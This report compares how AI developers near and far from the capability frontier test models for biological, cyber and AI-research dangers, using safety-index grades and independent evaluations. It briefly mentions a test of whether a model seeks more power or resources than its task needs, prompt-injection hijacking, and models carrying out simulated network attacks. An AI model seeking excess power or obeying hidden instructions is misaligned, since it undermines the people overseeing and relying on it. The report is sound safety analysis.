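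Cohere's framework shows that a company can know the leaders' list of risks and reject part of it. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Cohere excludes nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because it considers studies of these dangers "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". A missing test is therefore poor evidence that a developer was unaware of the risk.

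The same study, by the nonprofit SaferAI, found that most companies don't explain how they chose their risk domains. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they left out, and G42 had SaferAI's help. Copying would produce lists without reasons, but so would hasty drafting. Google DeepMind, a leader, also did no better than most followers.

### Practices not adopted and practices not invented

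SaferAI also calculated how well an imaginary company would score if it copied the best practice in the industry on each criterion.

| Area | Imaginary company | Median real company |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

Risk governance means deciding who is responsible for risk and who checks their work. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have had risk committees and internal audits for decades, so SaferAI suggests that the gap in governance may be a problem of adoption. Risk analysis means deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. Even the imaginary company scored badly on risk analysis, and the best real one, OpenAI, scored 28%. SaferAI suggests that good methods may not exist yet, which would make this a problem of innovation.

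A follower can't adopt a practice that nobody has invented, so weak risk analysis at a company such as Naver, which scored 7%, is partly a failure of the whole field. But lack of invention doesn't excuse the 32-point gap between Naver and the imaginary company, because other companies' frameworks already contain the better practices.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers most capable. G42, for instance, scored highest on external audits, with a commitment to annual audits. SaferAI suggests that leaders could learn from such followers, but also that a company may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when it is under less pressure to keep them.

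SaferAI also suggests that companies with less capable models may face less outside pressure to show that they manage risk thoroughly. It offers this as a possible explanation and did not test it. If the explanation is right, a follower could know exactly what the leaders do but not use that knowledge until its models attract attention.

### Ability without the test results

Distillation, as the industry loosely uses the term, means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can work well. When DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1, but one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%. Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs severalfold, though probably not tenfold.

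In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. *The AI Loophole*, a post on a personal blog, puts the scale at more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, later accused Moonshot of using outputs from Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and the US government sees China as a rival, so neither is neutral. The Decoder's report on Kratsios's accusation includes no reply from Moonshot.

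If the accusations are true, they matter here because distillation transfers a model's abilities but not what its developer learned by testing them. Another model can learn to write software from Claude's answers, but those answers don't contain the results of Anthropic's biology tests, which the follower's staff would have to read in the system card. Even then, a reassuring result for Claude might not hold for the new model, because distillation may copy some abilities better than others.

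The Decoder suggests that this happened with Kimi K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a data set of Claude's answers would contain little about advanced hacking. This could explain why Kimi did well on general benchmarks but scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, where the leading American models averaged 76.2%. If so, Anthropic's safeguards would have limited the dangerous abilities of a competitor's model as well as those of Anthropic's own users.

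When a leader's filters keep an ability out of the answers a follower distills, the follower may still be able to develop it eventually in its own training. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and changed only the later training, but GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on tests of building cyberattacks. Zhipu wrote that cyber ability had developed "faster than we expected".

### Would followers have found the risks anyway?

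The rival explanation is that followers would have discovered the same dangers without the leaders. This is plausible for cyber risks, because a company that sells a coding model will soon notice that the model can find security flaws, and many customers will want it to. Hacking contests also existed long before language models. The explanation is less convincing for biological weapons, where testing requires rare expertise and companies have no reason to advertise a high score.

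Zhipu's model card for GLM-5.3 fits this difference. It has results on three hacking benchmarks and none on biology, although SecureBio's tests were already in use elsewhere. If access to leaders' knowledge were enough to make followers test, Zhipu should have reported both. Zhipu may have adopted the cyber tests mainly because they interest customers, and used existing benchmarks because that was easier than writing its own. Reflection's biology tests are better evidence that inherited knowledge led to testing with little commercial value. But regulation could also have prompted them, since Reflection groups its tests under "systemic risk", a central term in the EU's AI Act.

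Original tests would help distinguish the explanations, because companies that discovered dangers independently should sometimes test for things the leaders had overlooked or devise methods the leaders lacked. Reflection has started one unusual experiment with the evaluation company Andon Labs, in which Beam runs a vending business in Reflection's New York office. In a later phase, Beam will issue its own currency, and testers will check whether it tries to gain more power or resources than the business needs. But this experiment builds on Andon Labs' earlier work, and most of Reflection's other tests came from outside the company.

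Risks missing from the leaders' lists would also be informative, because followers that depend on those lists would miss the same risks. SaferAI found that no company's framework commits it to a process for discovering unfamiliar kinds of risk, and it scored them all between 0 and 10% on that criterion. So far, there is much better evidence that followers borrow leaders' methods than that they needed leaders to alert them to the dangers.

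Internal records could show whether a particular company thought of a risk itself or took the idea from a leader. A plan for a virology test, dated before any leader had published one, would show that the company thought of the risk itself. If the plan cites a leader's system card, or the person who wrote it had just arrived from a leading developer, the company more likely took the idea from a leader.

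## Comparisons of developers' testing records, set against capability

Outsiders rarely see developers' internal records, so they compare what developers publish. The broadest comparison of this kind is the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute released its fourth edition in July 2026, covering nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the companies. Testing falls under the risk assessment domain, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, outside scrutiny and rewards for people who report flaws.

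| Developer | Overall score, July 2026 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Risk assessment, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | B |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Zhipu AI | 0.88 | D- | F | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D |
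| Mistral AI | 0.33 | F | F | Not graded |

The overall scores are a poor guide to testing because they also cover matters such as whistleblowing and military contracts. Zhipu and Alibaba rank above xAI overall, but xAI reports more tests than either. Small differences can also change a letter grade. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 points after December, which turned its C+ into a C.

Reviewers grade against absolute standards, with no explicit instruction to allow for capability. An F in risk assessment means "No credible assessment; serious harm uncontrolled." A developer that ran no tests on a harmless model would fit only the first half. One reviewer might fail it for the missing tests, while another might be more lenient because there was little harm to control. The grades may include some allowance for a lower need for testing, but nobody outside the panel can tell how much.

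Capability also affected which companies FLI included, since it selected them partly by their April 2026 rank on Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. DeepSeek was outside the top ten, but FLI kept it for one more edition because of its sustained investment in research. The index doesn't include Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K2.6 was 153 days behind the frontier in April by Epoch AI's scores, closer than the models of four companies in the index. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Leaving Moonshot out removes one of the few weakly tied developers that could help separate the effect of ties from that of distance.

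### Lag and testing side by side

The table below combines the grading sheets from the July 2026 index with lags calculated from a later version of Epoch's scores. The entries on tests are FLI's reading of the companies' documents. Epoch doesn't list the exact models that FLI graded for xAI, Alibaba and Mistral, so the table uses a related model for each. "Red-teaming" means experts try to get dangerous help out of the model.

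| Developer | Model graded | Lag at release | Biology and chemistry tests | Cyber tests | AI research tests | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0 days | Question sets, design tasks, outside testers | Hacking challenges, 15 simulated networks, outside testers | Four benchmarks | C+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70 days | Red-teaming, virology and DNA tasks | Hacking challenges, attacks on Firefox, outside testers | Capability trend, staff judgement | C+ |
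| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 days | Question sets, red-teaming, outside testers | Two sets of attack tasks, outside testers | Five research tasks | C+ |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 91 days (Grok 4.20) | Question sets | Two benchmarks | None | D- |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 141 days | Question sets, computational biology tasks | Hacking challenges, social engineering | Benchmarks, sabotage tests | D+ |
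| Alibaba Cloud | Qwen 3.5 Max | 251 days (Qwen 3.5 Plus) | None | None | None | F |
| DeepSeek | V4 | 260 days (V4 Pro) | None | None | None | F |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5 | 301 days | None | One score, not presented as a risk test | None | F |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 | 497 days (Mistral Medium 3.5) | None | None | None | F |

Lag behind the frontier alone comes close to predicting this ranking. The nine companies form 36 pairs, and the grades differ in 27 of them. The company nearer the frontier has the better grade in 26 of those 27 pairs. The exception is the pair of xAI and Meta.

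Ties to the safety community also predict much of the ranking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both the strongest ties and the shortest lags, so both explanations correctly predict the results of the 18 pairs that compare one of them with another company. That leaves nine pairs of weakly tied companies, if we count xAI as one. Lag correctly predicts eight of these, which is some evidence that distance matters by itself. But all eight compare Meta or xAI with Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu or Mistral, and being American and having a published safety framework each predict those results equally well.

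Some of the lags are also uncertain. xAI released Grok 4.1 in November 2025, between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. It was seven months behind the frontier if it was only as capable as Grok 4, but at the frontier if it matched Grok 4.20. Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind in Epoch's May 2026 data and is nearly five months behind in the later version. The earlier figure would put Meta roughly level with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which have much better grades.

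### The December 2025 index

The near-perfect fit does not hold for the previous edition, from December 2025, in which the Future of Life Institute graded eight companies on older models. By the same Epoch scores, OpenAI's GPT-5 and the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro were at the frontier when they came out. DeepSeek's R1 trailed the frontier by 34 days, Grok 4 by 84, Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 166, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max by 177, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick by 206 and Zhipu's GLM-4.6 by 287.

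Anthropic got a B for risk assessment, while DeepSeek and xAI got Ds, although lag alone would predict better records for R1 and Grok 4 than for Sonnet 4.5. Zhipu, which had the longest lag, got a D+. Among the 21 pairs of companies with different grades, lag correctly predicts which company did better in 13 pairs and gets seven wrong. In the remaining pair, the lags are equal. Ties to the safety community correctly predict the higher grade in all 15 pairs of a strongly tied and a weakly tied company.

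Epoch's index tends to underrate Claude, so Sonnet 4.5 was probably less than 166 days behind the frontier. R1 was also already old when it was graded. DeepSeek had released it in January 2025, and an update released that May was 162 days behind. These corrections would improve the fit, but Grok 4 would remain an exception unless the index overstates Sonnet 4.5's lag by nearly three months.

DeepSeek's record suggests why the fit differs so much between the editions. FLI's December grading sheet shows no dangerous-capability tests for R1, when DeepSeek's lag was 34 days, and the July sheet shows none for V4, when the lag was 260 days. DeepSeek reported no tests even when its lag was short, but an analyst who saw only the July data might attribute their absence to the long lag.

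That doesn't refute the explanation that less capable models need less testing, because the need depends on a model's capability, not on how far it trails the frontier. V4 Pro was much more capable than R1, so DeepSeek probably needed more testing in April 2026 than in January 2025, even though it had fallen further behind.

Changes in grades between editions are harder to interpret than changes in the tests themselves. DeepSeek's grade fell from D to F, although the entries for its dangerous-capability tests were empty in both editions. A few panel members were different, and the reviewers may have become stricter.

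### xAI near the frontier

Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025, at most three months behind the frontier. xAI published little about the model's dangerous capabilities at launch. The model card FLI links to is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

The card reports tests on four sets of biology and chemistry questions and two cyber benchmarks, as well as tests for deception and manipulation. It has nothing on AI research. According to the card, xAI ran its final evaluations on the version it released, but that doesn't show whether it finished them before the launch. FLI recommended that xAI allow more testing before future releases than it had for Grok 4.

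Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an unusually close match for Grok 4. Epoch scores it at 146.93 and Grok 4 at 146.91, and Anthropic released it 82 days later. Anthropic's system card had 12 pages on biological risk, while xAI's had about one page on biology and chemistry. Anthropic also used 23 unpublished hacking challenges and had the model attack simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. It tested whether the model could automate AI research and investigated the model's alignment at length.

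Lower need can't explain this difference. The two models were about equally capable, and Grok 4 was closer to the frontier at release. Inherited knowledge can't explain it either, because xAI could have borrowed many more tests than it did. Several of the tests it did run came from other organisations, including a text-only version of SecureBio's virology test.

The comparison does not show that ties to the safety community caused the difference in testing. xAI was a young company, and FLI's reviewers later found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team. That could be a result of weak ties, or of the priorities of one founder, who has warned about AI risk for years. Still, this comparison is more informative than most comparisons with Chinese companies, because both developers are American and released their models in the same summer and autumn.

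xAI's reporting became quicker but not much broader. Its card for Grok 4.1 carries the date of the model's launch, 17 November 2025. It covers biology, chemistry, cyber and deception, but still has no AI research tests. The July 2026 reviewers described the evaluations as having "gaping holes", and found no procedure that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release.

### Anthropic when it was behind

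Anthropic was itself behind the frontier in 2023. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 126.2 and Claude 2, released that July, at 119.5. The margins of error overlap, but few people at the time would have put Claude 2 ahead. The first Anthropic model to match GPT-4 was Claude 3 Opus, released almost a year after GPT-4.

In July 2023, Anthropic reported that it had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts investigating whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. That September it published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to testing for catastrophic risks. METR, then called ARC Evals, had already tested early versions of both GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to copy themselves and acquire resources.

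A strongly tied developer therefore tested even though it was behind. The 2026 table has no such case, because every developer in it with a long lag has weak ties. Anthropic may have tested early because it expected to reach the frontier soon. But many trailing developers also aim to reach it, and FLI kept DeepSeek in its index because of the company's pursuit of "superintelligence-level research".

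Meta released Llama 2 a week after Claude 2, and Epoch scores it lower, at 113.6. In its paper on the model, Meta mentioned tests for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but gave them only a few lines and called the findings marginal. Meta, a weakly tied developer further behind, had thus thought of the same risks. The two companies differed in the effort they reported and in what they committed to do next.

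### Meta and Mistral

Meta has published three quite different amounts of testing at three different distances from the frontier:

| Model | Release | Lag by Epoch's scores | Reported testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 33 days | Uplift studies for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 206 days | Tests mentioned, almost no methods or results |
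| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 141 days | Detailed tests in biology, chemistry, cyber and loss of control |

For Llama 3.1, Meta had 62 volunteers attempt hacking tasks with and without the model. In a second study, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Meta found no significant uplift in either study. Meta did not disclose the scope or methods of its biological and chemical tests for Llama 4.

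Meta's report on Muse Spark devotes more than 50 pages to catastrophic risks. Meta tested a version without refusals and brought in outside testers such as SecureBio and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. It concluded that without safeguards the model met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Meta also told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing ended before broad internal use of the model. At OpenAI, a leader with stronger ties, outside testing ended after broad internal use began.

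Meta's reporting was therefore thinnest when the company was furthest behind the frontier, as we would expect if developers that lag have less need to test. But before Muse Spark, Meta also reorganised its AI leadership and adopted a new safety framework, and California's transparency law took effect. The explanation also fits the models' absolute capability less well than their lag. Llama 3.1 was the weakest of the three models and had the least need for an uplift study, yet it got one. Llama 4 was more capable and also open-weight, which should have increased the need for testing, but Meta reported less.

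Mistral has a stronger case than any other company in the index that its models need less testing. Mistral Medium 3.5 came out in April 2026 with a score of 142.5, about the same as OpenAI's o1, which was then 16 months old. OpenAI had considered early versions of o1 useful to experts but not a serious help to novices.

Even Mistral was approaching the capability level at which Anthropic had added safeguards. Mistral Medium 3.5 scores half a point below Claude Opus 4, which has a general capability score of 143.0 from Epoch. Anthropic released Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out dangerous help with weapons. Epoch's scores are too imprecise to place Medium 3.5 safely below Opus 4, and a general score doesn't show how much either model knows about biology. FLI found no tests from Mistral in any of the five risk areas it checked, and its reviewers wrote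 that Mistral's leadership "consistently downplays" frontier risk. If they are right, Mistral might not have tested a stronger model either.

Meta and Mistral are both weakly tied Western developers, so the strength of their ties can't explain the contrast between them. Distance from the capability frontier could explain it, but so could Meta's far greater wealth.

### Developers at the same level

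GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are often put in the same capability class, and Epoch AI scores them at 126.2, 129.0 and 133.1. OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, including specialists in biological and cyber risks. Meta ran its uplift studies on Llama 3.1 sixteen months later. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 included no dangerous-capability tests.

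V3 was the most capable of the three models, so a lower need for testing can't explain the difference, but knowledge inherited from other developers' tests might. By the time DeepSeek released V3, OpenAI and Meta had published fairly reassuring results for slightly weaker models, and Anthropic had tested a Claude model at about V3's level. As with R1, DeepSeek could have relied on those results instead of running its own tests, and at V3's level that would have been defensible.

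The excuse is much weaker at GPT-5's level of capability. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and treated it as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. FLI's grading sheet lists several sets of virology and laboratory questions for it, with baselines from human experts and further tests by SecureBio. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used hacking challenges and five simulated networks, and an outside company ran its own tests. OpenAI also had GPT-5 debug research code and replicate machine-learning papers.

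DeepSeek released V4 Pro more than eight months after GPT-5. Epoch scores it at 149.2, against 150.0 for GPT-5, and CAISI also found the two similar. DeepSeek rated its model higher. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, the company's technical paper compares V4's reasoning and agentic abilities to those of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and puts it three to six months behind the frontier. FLI found no dangerous-capability tests for V4 in any risk area.

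This time, the leaders' findings gave DeepSeek a reason to test. OpenAI had reported that a model at this level might give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. V4 Pro is also open-weight, so DeepSeek could not rely on the safeguards OpenAI had added.

V4 Pro did no better than the small GPT-5.4 mini on CAISI's hacking challenges. DeepSeek could cite this as evidence that its model was weaker than GPT-5 in the areas that matter for catastrophic risk. But DeepSeek would have needed its own cyber tests to know about this weakness before release, and a low cyber score is little evidence of how capable a model is in biology.

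| Model | Release | Epoch score | Biology tests reported | Cyber tests reported | AI research tests reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | Public benchmarks | Public benchmarks | None |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.2 | None | One performance score | None |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive |
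| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | None | None | None |

In this table, the developers with the strongest ties report the most testing at each level. The developer's country could explain much of this pattern, because the two models with the least reported testing are both Chinese. Only the comparison between Anthropic and xAI avoids this problem, and it is a single pair.

### Tests that developers ran but did not publish

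"None" in these tables means that FLI found no published test. Its survey helps to distinguish tests that a company never ran from those it ran without publishing, but only five of the nine companies answered in 2026. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for earlier editions.

Missing test results in Zhipu's entries can mean either that testing was not published or that it was not done. The sheet records that Zhipu released the same version of GLM-5 on which it had run its final round of safety evaluations, but gives no details of those evaluations, so some unpublished testing probably took place. Zhipu also confirmed to the Future of Life Institute that it had not commissioned outside testing before release.

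Chinese developers may report more to regulators than to the public. However, FLI found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers frontier AI risks or prescribes how to assess them. A draft standard in Shanghai lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the capabilities of concern, but its specific testing requirement covers only cyberattacks. Private filings are therefore more likely to contain cyber tests than thorough biology tests.

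Publication delays can also change a comparison's result. A study of Grok 4 in late July 2025 would have recorded almost no testing, while one in September would have recorded six biology, chemistry and cyber benchmarks. Llama 4's card has a different gap, since Meta said it had tested the model but readers cannot judge how well.

If developers that test thoroughly are also more willing to publish, public records exaggerate the differences in testing. Strong ties could increase publication by themselves, for example because safety researchers want colleagues elsewhere to read their results. An analyst would then mistake a difference in openness for a difference in caution. But DeepSeek would need to have done a lot of unpublished testing to fill its empty rows, and a company with reassuring results would have good reasons to publish them.

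### Thorough tests and weak ones

Two developers can report the same test and do very different amounts of work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic gave its model 30 attempts at each hacking challenge and that OpenAI gave its model 12. Both counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a model has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its expected score is:

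- with one attempt, 5%
- with 12 attempts, 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%
- with 30 attempts, 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The model is the same in all three cases, but only the last score looks alarming.

Tools can affect test scores as much as the number of attempts does. In 2024 Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, reran hacking tests that Meta had published. The best score on one set of tests, which covered a common flaw called a buffer overflow, had been 5%. It rose to 100% when the team gave models a debugger, a way to browse the code and more room to reason. A developer relying on the original result could have concluded that its model was far from dangerous.

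Leaders also differ in how much they disclose about elicitation. In July 2025, FLI found nothing in Google DeepMind's reports about tools, repeated attempts or model versions without refusals, even though the company was near the frontier and had strong ties. A year later, Google DeepMind described its methods in some detail. Meta went further than it had for Llama 4, allowing up to 30 attempts at each challenge and giving the model a full set of hacking tools. xAI reported that it tested without safeguards but disclosed little else about elicitation.

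None of the nine companies reported an uplift trial with human participants, the most direct test, for the model that FLI graded in July 2026. Anthropic had run two such trials for Claude Opus 4.6 but relied on experts and automated tasks for Opus 4.7, which was less capable than Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview.

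## Independent tests of whether trailing models were below danger thresholds

Some developers skipped tests on the grounds that their models were too weak to be dangerous. Government institutes and independent researchers have since tested several of these models, so we can check whether that was true, and for which dangers.

### When followers should have crossed

If followers reach each level of ability a fixed time after the leaders, a simple sum gives the date when they should have reached a threshold:

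follower's crossing date = leaders' crossing date + lag

Anthropic acted first on biological and chemical weapons. In May 2025, its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced the release of Claude Opus 4 with stronger measures against misuse and theft of the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar step on 17 July 2025, when its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) announced the company's first High rating for cyber, which went to a coding model.

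A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable range for the leading Chinese developers, and gives these dates:

| Danger | Leader's first rating | With a four-month lag | With an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Anthropic, May 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, July 2025 | November 2025 | March 2026 |
| Cyber | OpenAI, February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |

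These developers should therefore have crossed the danger threshold in biology between September 2025 and March 2026, and in cyber between June and October 2026. Mistral was about 16 months behind when it released Medium 3.5 in April 2026, so by the same calculation it should have crossed the biology threshold between September and November 2026.

The biology dates are less reliable because they are based on a lag measured with general and cyber benchmarks. They also depend on counting the two leading developers' ratings as threshold crossings, although neither developer was sure that its model had crossed the threshold.

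### What the leaders' ratings establish

Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the new protections. Its policy requires them when a model reaches the threshold or when the company can't show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic had been able to show that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold.

OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and its test results were mixed. The system did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, although even the much older GPT-4o had beaten the average human score of 40%. It scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates on 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts thought the system could greatly help graduate students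 with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a less experienced person back by months. OpenAI decided on the High rating because its earlier models were already "on the cusp" and small improvements add up.

The ratings bear on the need for testing, though they do not prove that either model was dangerous. A developer can justify skipping tests only if its model is clearly below the threshold. In mid-2025, two leading developers with extensive test results could no longer say this of their own models, so a trailing developer with an equally capable model and no results of its own could hardly have been more certain.

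Testers often report which older model a trailing model most resembles, so readers can look up how leading developers rated models at that level.

| Trailing model | Release | Similar leading models | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 | High | Below the first High model |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | GPT-5 overall, Opus 4.5 on narrow cyber tasks | High | Below the first High model |
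| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | GPT-5.2 overall, GPT-5.3-Codex on narrow cyber tasks | High | Level with it on narrow tasks |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | None named, but stronger than GLM-5.2 in cyber | Not compared | Probably level or beyond |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 on cyber ranges | Not compared | Beyond it |

The biology column is an inference from overall ability.

### Biology

The first useful result inside the predicted window is for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November 2025. CAISI tested it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, where it scored 83.8%, against 78.8% for Opus 4 and 86.9% for GPT-5. That fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence, because DeepSeek's updated R1, released in the same month as Opus 4, also beat Opus 4, with 81.3%. Either DeepSeek had no lag in scientific knowledge, or GPQA is too coarse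 to measure the capabilities that worried Anthropic.

*An Independent Safety Evaluation of Kimi K2.5* (April 2026) looked more directly at dual-use ability, which serves both legitimate and harmful work. It found Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 similar to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with fewer refusals. OpenAI had treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry since its release, and still treated recent models that way in February 2026. If this comparison holds, Kimi K2.5, which anyone could download, had reached a level at which OpenAI thought extra safeguards were necessary.

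CAISI placed GLM-5.2 at about the level of GPT-5.2 overall. On FrontierScience, a benchmark of hard science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, each with a standard error of about three points. GLM-5.2 answered CAISI's sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models did, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI graded how fully the model complied and did not check whether the answers were correct, so this result is evidence of the model's willingness to help but provides little evidence of its ability.

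Reflection AI's Beam model scored about twice as high as the median expert on questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, but most participants in the company's small uplift study scored zero, whether they used Beam or Kimi K3. A model can apparently outperform experts at answering questions and still not enable a novice to produce a workable plan.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) gives the reason to expect such a gap: benchmarks don't capture the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the related criticism that automated tests, though easy to repeat, don't model the back-and-forth of real misuse. Most of the independent evidence on trailing models comes from such tests.

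Meta's "high risk" finding for Muse Spark is the clearest case of a trailing developer testing in detail and discovering a problem. Meta was testing its own model, so the result is not independent, but the company had little reason to exaggerate the risk.

Together, these results make it hard to argue that the leading Chinese models were clearly below the biology threshold by spring 2026, but they are far from showing that any of those models would help a novice make a weapon.

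### Cyber before the summer of 2026

Independent tests suggest that trailing models stayed below danger thresholds for longer in cyber. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested a range of models in July 2025 and found none that crossed its "yellow lines", or early-warning levels, for cyber offence. In November 2025, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on known security flaws, compared with 66.7% for Opus 4. Opus 4 was almost six months older, and OpenAI did not rate any of its own models High in cyber until February 2026.

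Kimi K2.5's resemblance to GPT-5.2 therefore puts it above the leading developers' danger threshold in biology but below it in cyber. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.2-Codex, its coding model of that generation, was very capable at cyber but did not reach the High threshold. DeepSeek V4 Pro was in a similar position in April 2026, since AISI found it no better than Claude Opus 4.5 at cyber.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

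Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, 131 days after OpenAI gave its first High cyber rating, to GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI found that the two models performed about equally well on narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. The prediction of a crossing in June, at the early end of the window, therefore looks right for narrow tasks. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", where a model must carry out a whole attack, GLM-5.2 only got as far as Opus 4.5. A developer that cared mainly about complete attacks could still have argued in June that its model was below the threshold.

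Zhipu would have needed test results to make that argument, and CAISI notes that it reported none for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In CAISI's own tests, the model scored well below the leading models at the time. It solved 39% of the CTF-Archive hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5, and earned 21% of the available points on ExploitBench, against 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

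The best evidence that trailing models needed less cyber testing comes from a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Kimi K3 achieved full code execution on none of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the strongest models averaged 20. Other results in the assessment are some evidence against a lower need for testing. Kimi K3 got an average of six steps further through "The Last Ones" than GLM-5.2 and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six and seven times in ten for the two strongest models that had completed it earlier. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

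Kimi K3's score of none out of 41 shows that it was far below the strongest American models of July 2026. It does not establish that Kimi K3 was below the danger threshold, because the frontier had moved a long way since OpenAI first rated a model High in February. AISI describes the advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April as among the largest it had observed. Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2, which had matched the February model on narrow tasks, so it could have been past the threshold while still well behind the frontier.

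Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws doesn't rule out a low success rate. If it had a 7% chance of success on each flaw, and the attempts were independent, it would fail on all 41 about one time in twenty (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 5%). The result is good evidence that full code execution was rare for Kimi K3, but occasional success may be enough for an attacker with many targets.

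### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July, AISI warned that its measured gap didn't predict whether open models would repeat the spring's advances. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's October model matched Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new cyber ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier that June, four months after OpenAI's first High rating.

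One of the ranges, "Doing Life", simulates a small corporate network with up-to-date machines and real-time antivirus software. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models, since equally capable models would often differ by one success. Neither finished the hardest range, "Zero Energy". A successful Kimi run cost about $42, according to Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026).

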